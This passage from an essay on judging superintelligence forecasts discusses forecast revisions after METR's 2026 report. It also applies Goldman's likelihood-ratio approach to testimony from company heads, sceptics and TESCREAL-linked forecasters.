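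According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus users' estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

Sarma and colleagues think the trend is more convincing because forecasters using different methods all moved in the same direction. But these forecasters are less independent than they look, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build models all watched the same chatbots improve, and many read one another's forecasts. If one group overreacted to ChatGPT, the others probably did too.

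Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. The dates are not perfectly comparable, because until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed no such slowdown. Since then, all its forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

The latest change followed a report on 5 November 2026 by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, this kind of speed-up had been further behind the scenario than any other measure of progress they tracked. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario's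 forecast was too cautious, although it had looked too bold in January.

METR's estimate may be wrong, though. It ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure that persuaded Kokotajlo and his colleagues to bring their dates forward.

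A good forecaster should not be able to guess which way her next revision will go. If she expects tomorrow's report to make superintelligence seem closer, she should bring her date forward today. Zvi complains that many people broke this rule before METR's report, even though AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also thinks some of them then overreacted. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while every *AI 2027* author who made the new forecast thought it likely.

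### Whether any record earns extra weight

Experts assigned 3.7 times as much probability to AI winning olympiad gold as superforecasters did (8.6% ÷ 2.3%). On the other three AI questions, they assigned between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much probability to what happened. If the four questions were unrelated, we could multiply these ratios, and the experts would have given the whole set of results about 65 times as much probability, which would be a strong reason to prefer their forecasts on AI.

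But the four questions are closely related, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. If the forecasts on all four depended on a single guess about how fast those models would improve, the experts' real advantage would be about 3 to 1. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. This evidence seems to justify expecting somewhat faster progress on benchmarks than superforecasters predict, but not ignoring their forecasts on other subjects.

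The tournament also did not show whose views on the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the rest. The AI Digest survey gave a similar result for schools of thought. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task only after 2030 predicted 2025 slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

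It is hard to compare how accurate the scaling school's critics and members have been, because many critics make few forecasts that can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write detailed scenarios, and people who think a breakthrough is still needed can seldom say when it will come. Someone who makes no checkable forecasts can't be shown to be wrong, so it would be unfair to rate them as more accurate than people who took that risk.

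An individual's good result is even weaker evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. In November 2026 she wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as Mother Jones reports. Her result is a reason to take her seriously, but the survey had only ten questions with a clear outcome, and someone would have come third even if all 421 people had been guessing. If she keeps finishing near the top, luck will be a much less likely explanation. Her remark about superintelligence can't be scored as a forecast, because she gave no probability and warned that the reasoning was naive.

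The tournament's next questions have deadlines in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters' judgement about AI will look much worse, because experts gave that outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, we will have learned almost nothing about which group to trust, because superforecasters gave that outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as experts did (99 ÷ 91).

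## When a forecast should be discounted because of its source

A forecast deserves little weight if its source would probably have made it whether or not it was true. This may be the case for the head of an AI company, who has something to sell, or for a member of a movement that has expected superintelligence for decades. Someone who hears such a forecast should go on believing what she believed before. Critics need a separate argument to claim that superintelligence isn't coming, though they often treat a forecaster's motives as a sign that it isn't.

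### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Hardwig had no solution for a patient whose doctors contradict each other. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could help such a patient, or any other layperson who has to choose between experts.

| Kind of evidence | Applied to superintelligence forecasts |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A reader can see whether a forecaster answers his critics, even if she can't tell whether the answer is right |
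| Agreement from other experts | She can find out how many researchers expect superintelligence by the same date, and whether they all got the idea from one place |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Hinton's Nobel Prize shows that scientists admire his research, but nobody awards prizes for dating superintelligence |
| Interests and biases | She can ask whether the forecaster owns shares in an AI company or is promoting a book |
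| Track record | She can look up his earlier forecasts about AI, though most will concern much nearer events |

If one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even if she only half follows the argument. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because trained debaters can produce them without knowing much. Company heads give a great many interviews, so their fluency is weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

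Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. In 2000, ordinary people could not check a prediction that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, people can trust her without understanding her methods. Superintelligence forecasts will also become easier to check, but too late for anyone deciding whom to believe today.

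*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably reach better-justified views this way. Goldman offers only possible solutions, and they are hard to apply to superintelligence because the track records are short and the experts disagree. A reader can more easily discover the experts' interests and shared sources, but still has to decide how much they matter.

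### What one speaker's word is worth

Goldman measures the value of an expert's opinion by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the opinion is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update her belief, a reader multiplies her odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. She then hears from either the head of an AI company or a scientist with no stake in the matter. The inputs below are invented.

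| | Company head | Scientist with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of predicting it if it is coming | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of predicting it if it is not | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4 |
| Her belief if the speaker predicts it | 24% | 50% |
| Her belief if the speaker does not | 8% | 11% |

The company head is more likely than the scientist to predict superintelligence when it is coming, but his prediction is weaker evidence because he would probably make it even if it weren't. This result depends heavily on the 0.7 probability that he would make a false prediction, which nobody has measured. If a reader puts that probability at 0.3 instead, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her belief rises to 43%.

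If he doesn't predict superintelligence, her belief should fall to 8%, further than if the scientist didn't predict it. A man with so much to gain would almost certainly have mentioned superintelligence if he saw it coming. For the same reason, a company head who says that his own methods won't lead to superintelligence deserves close attention.

Hearing the prediction should lower her belief only if the ratio is below 1, meaning he is more likely to predict superintelligence when it isn't coming than when it is. This is possible, since a company whose research has stalled might make grander promises to keep its investors. If he would predict it 80% of the time when it isn't coming and 60% of the time when it is, her belief should drop from 20% to 16%. But a critic who reasons this way needs evidence that struggling companies make bolder forecasts than successful ones, not just that companies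 have a financial motive.

### Ten speakers and one argument

If ten scientists each had a likelihood ratio of 4 and had reached their views independently, their combined ratio would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, which would raise the reader's belief from 20% to more than 99.99%. Even ten company heads would raise it to 76%. Most people would rightly refuse to become that certain on the word of ten people, because the ten have probably read the same papers and talked to one another.

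Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing from them. In general, the value of a second opinion depends on how likely the second expert was to agree:

ratio for the second expert = P(agrees with the first | claim is true) ÷ P(agrees with the first | claim is false)

Both probabilities assume that the first expert has already endorsed the claim. If the second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". She can still disagree with the first expert, as she does here a fifth of the time, but she is just as likely to do so when the claim is true as when it is false.

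Experts can also depend on one another without copying. Suppose all ten scientists base their forecasts on METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete, and each predicts superintelligence within ten years if the graph seems to point that way. If the graph would seem to do so with probability 0.6 when superintelligence is coming and 0.15 when it isn't, the ten predictions together have a ratio of 4, the same as a single prediction, because a misleading graph would mislead all ten scientists. Hearing all ten should therefore bring the reader only to 50%, as hearing one would.

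A second scientist's agreement is stronger evidence if she might have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways she could have done so. She may have reached her conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she may have tested the first scientist's reasons against objections he had missed. Suppose she would agree 90% of the time if superintelligence is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't. Her agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if it's coming as if it isn't, so it raises the reader's belief from 50% to 60%.

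This is also why a majority isn't automatically right. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their movement's leaders. Most surveyed AAAI members expressed doubts about scaling. Those doubts are strong evidence if the members worked them out for themselves, but much weaker if they took them from a few prominent critics. The survey doesn't show which they did.

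### The argument from interest

Critics who distrust the companies' forecasts usually reason something like this:

1. AI companies gain money, staff and influence when people believe that superintelligence is near.
2. They gain from alarming forecasts as well as hopeful ones, because both make their products seem powerful.
3. People tend to say, and often come to believe, what benefits them.
4. So company heads would probably predict superintelligence even if it were not coming.
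5. So their predictions are weak evidence that it is.

The conclusion follows because the fourth step describes a speaker with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Goldman supports the third premise with some evidence from medicine. In a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of the drugs they expect to do well. But a reader who saw only the company studies would still have too favourable a view of new drugs in general.

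*Tech Policy Press Article* (2025), from the Swiss research institute Human-IST, makes the stronger claim that hype is "a deliberate project" that often benefits elites. But a speaker's interest in a forecast can be a reason to discount it even if the hype isn't deliberate. An executive who has sincerely talked himself into a forecast is no more reliable than one who is lying, if both would have made it regardless of the evidence.

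For the second premise, critics often cite Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the passage. He meant writers and academics who accept the promoters' picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if covering a start-up's press release with "hellscapes". Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as its guest, applies the idea to warnings of extinction.

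Vinsel's passage is mainly about the critics, so it doesn't establish that companies profit from alarm. But it does raise the problem that critics may depend on companies' claims. If a critic bases a warning about a company's next system on claims she hasn't checked, and those claims are false, her warning is probably false too. A reader who hears the company's promise and the critic's warning may think that two opponents agree on how powerful AI will be, when both statements rest on the company's claims.

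The usual reply to the argument from interest is that some warnings go against the speaker's own interest. In the invented example, suppose the company head's 0.9 probability of making the prediction if it is true consists of 0.7 for honest belief and 0.2 for salesmanship, and his 0.7 probability of making it if it is false consists of 0.2 for honest error and 0.5 for salesmanship. If an honest believer would make the prediction even at a large loss and a salesman would not, a prediction made at such a loss has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. It would raise the reader's belief to 47%, almost as high as the disinterested scientist's prediction would.

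Someone who makes a personal sacrifice over a forecast is probably not just selling something, but could still be wrong. The sacrifice may also be evidence for only some of their claims. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he thought superintelligence likely by any particular date, because a person could sensibly resign over a 10% chance of catastrophe.

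Defenders of the forecasts can also point to people with no product to sell. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave a median chance of 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically relevant domain by 2100. Company profits can't easily explain that figure. But a forecast for 2100 gives little support to a company head who says five years. Financial interest is therefore a much better reason to doubt the companies' dates than to doubt that very powerful AI will ever arrive.

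A reader should check whether forecasters who appear to have no stake in the outcome do have one. A safety researcher with no shares in any company, for example, may still depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) treats AI researchers as key producers of hype about their own field, and Vinsel complains that academics have won large grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice than a personal one, because every expert the novice consults may have it.

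A speaker's stake in a forecast justifies a large discount when the reader has only the speaker's word to go on, as when a company head announces a date or describes results from an unreleased system. It justifies a much smaller discount when outsiders can repeat the tests, though it may still affect which results the speaker publishes. If a company ran twenty tests and reported only the best five, all five could be accurate and still give the wrong impression.

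### The argument from origin

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known account of where the ambition to build AGI came from. They trace it to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits, and Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed the idea. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they find a religion-like belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse in all seven movements.

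People who use this history to dismiss the forecasts need an argument like the following:

1. Forecasts of superintelligence come from the TESCREAL movements.
2. Members of those movements expect a paradise or an apocalypse, as many religious believers do.
3. They hold this expectation because it gives them meaning or hope, whatever the evidence.
4. So superintelligence is probably not coming.

Gebru and Torres's paper is mainly about the values that make people want to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, calls these values the "normative framework" behind that goal. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose, and that researchers should build systems with specific uses. They could be right about all of this even if superintelligence arrived in 2030.

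The first premise is too broad. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots, but Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Brennan, in the critical essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. The premise is more defensible as a claim about who spread the forecasts and funded research on them.

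Brennan also points out that people Torres and Gebru group together can disagree completely. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Their shared background evidently doesn't determine whether they expect harm. But Brennan says the two men share some assumptions, including that the future will get very strange very quickly, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. So the example doesn't rule out that their background influences when they expect superintelligence.

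Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence, but chemists accept the ring because it fits their experiments. Similarly, if someone first hoped for superintelligence because he was afraid of dying, his fear isn't evidence about whether AI will keep improving. Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is over factual questions like that one.

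A better version of the argument drops the claim that superintelligence isn't coming. If members of a movement would predict superintelligence whatever the evidence, they are equally likely to predict it whether it is coming or not. Their predictions then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reader who starts out thinking superintelligence is 20% likely should stay at 20%, however many of them she hears. This version commits no fallacy, because it concerns only the value of their testimony, but it needs evidence that their forecasts don't respond to events.

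That evidence is mixed. Some believers have kept expecting superintelligence after earlier dates passed, but we would see this whether nothing could change their minds or they had honestly underestimated a hard problem. Kokotajlo has moved his date in both directions, so his forecasts clearly respond to something. Still, he moved it by only a few years, and someone could adjust a date every few months without ever doubting that superintelligence is close. A reader could ask a forecaster today what would persuade her that it is at least forty years away. Suppose she says that she would accept this if AI made no progress on long tasks before 2030. If AI makes none, whether she keeps her word will tell the reader more about whether evidence can change her mind than a study of where her ideas came from.

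It is reasonable to discount a forecast because of the forecaster's background when he gives no reasons that an outsider can examine, or when he can't name anything that would change his mind. It is also reasonable to count people who learned a forecast from one another as little more than one source. But a forecaster's background doesn't justify ignoring public evidence that he cites, such as METR's tests of AI systems, because the results are the same whoever reports them.

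The arguments from interest and from origin are also in tension. Torres holds that the race to build AGI emerged from the TESCREAL movement. If the founders of the AI companies came out of that movement, they expected superintelligence before they had anything to sell, so profit can't be why they first believed in it. A critic can combine the two arguments by saying that ideology started the belief and money now sustains it. But she then needs evidence for both claims, and can't switch from one to the other whenever a forecaster has no financial stake or doesn't share the ideology.

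### Sceptics have interests and schools too

LeCun (2023) called Vinsel's essay on criti-hype "excellent" while working for Meta, and a company that builds AI has an obvious reason to want governments not to take talk of catastrophe too seriously. Bender and Hanna, two of the best-known critics of AI hype, have written a book about fighting it, which would presumably sell fewer copies if readers decided the forecasts were right. A professor who has spent thirty years on methods that compete with neural networks has a reputation to protect. These interests are mostly smaller than those of the leading AI companies, but people can care more about being right than about money.

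The same calculation applies to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic would deny that superintelligence will arrive within ten years with probability 0.95 if it won't and 0.8 if it will. Her denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84, and lowers the reader's belief only from 20% to 17%. If she unexpectedly said instead that it would arrive, the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, as high as the disinterested scientist's.

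People who warn about AI can be as quick as their critics to explain why opponents hold their views instead of answering their arguments. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They promise in their introduction to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. The later position is fairer, but they still attribute the lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education, which explains why the sceptics are wrong without first showing that they are.

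They are more generous to their own side. They argue that AI safety research can't be a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the problem proved easier than expected and the researchers lost their jobs. Even though humanity would benefit, the researchers would be out of work, so they still have an interest in finding the problem hard. A reader who discounts LeCun's opinion because of his employer should discount theirs somewhat too.

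The argument from origin can also be used against sceptics. Many economists expect slow change because they learned to compare new technologies with electricity, and some computer scientists work in departments where talk of superintelligence is embarrassing. These influences don't make slow progress less likely, just as transhumanism doesn't make fast progress less likely. Again, it is more useful to ask whether anything would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mostly about adoption, so evidence can count against it even though they refuse to let a breakthrough do so. If hospitals, courts and factories handed most of their work to AI within two or three years and Narayanan and Kapoor still called it a normal technology, readers would have good reason to stop counting their opinion as evidence.
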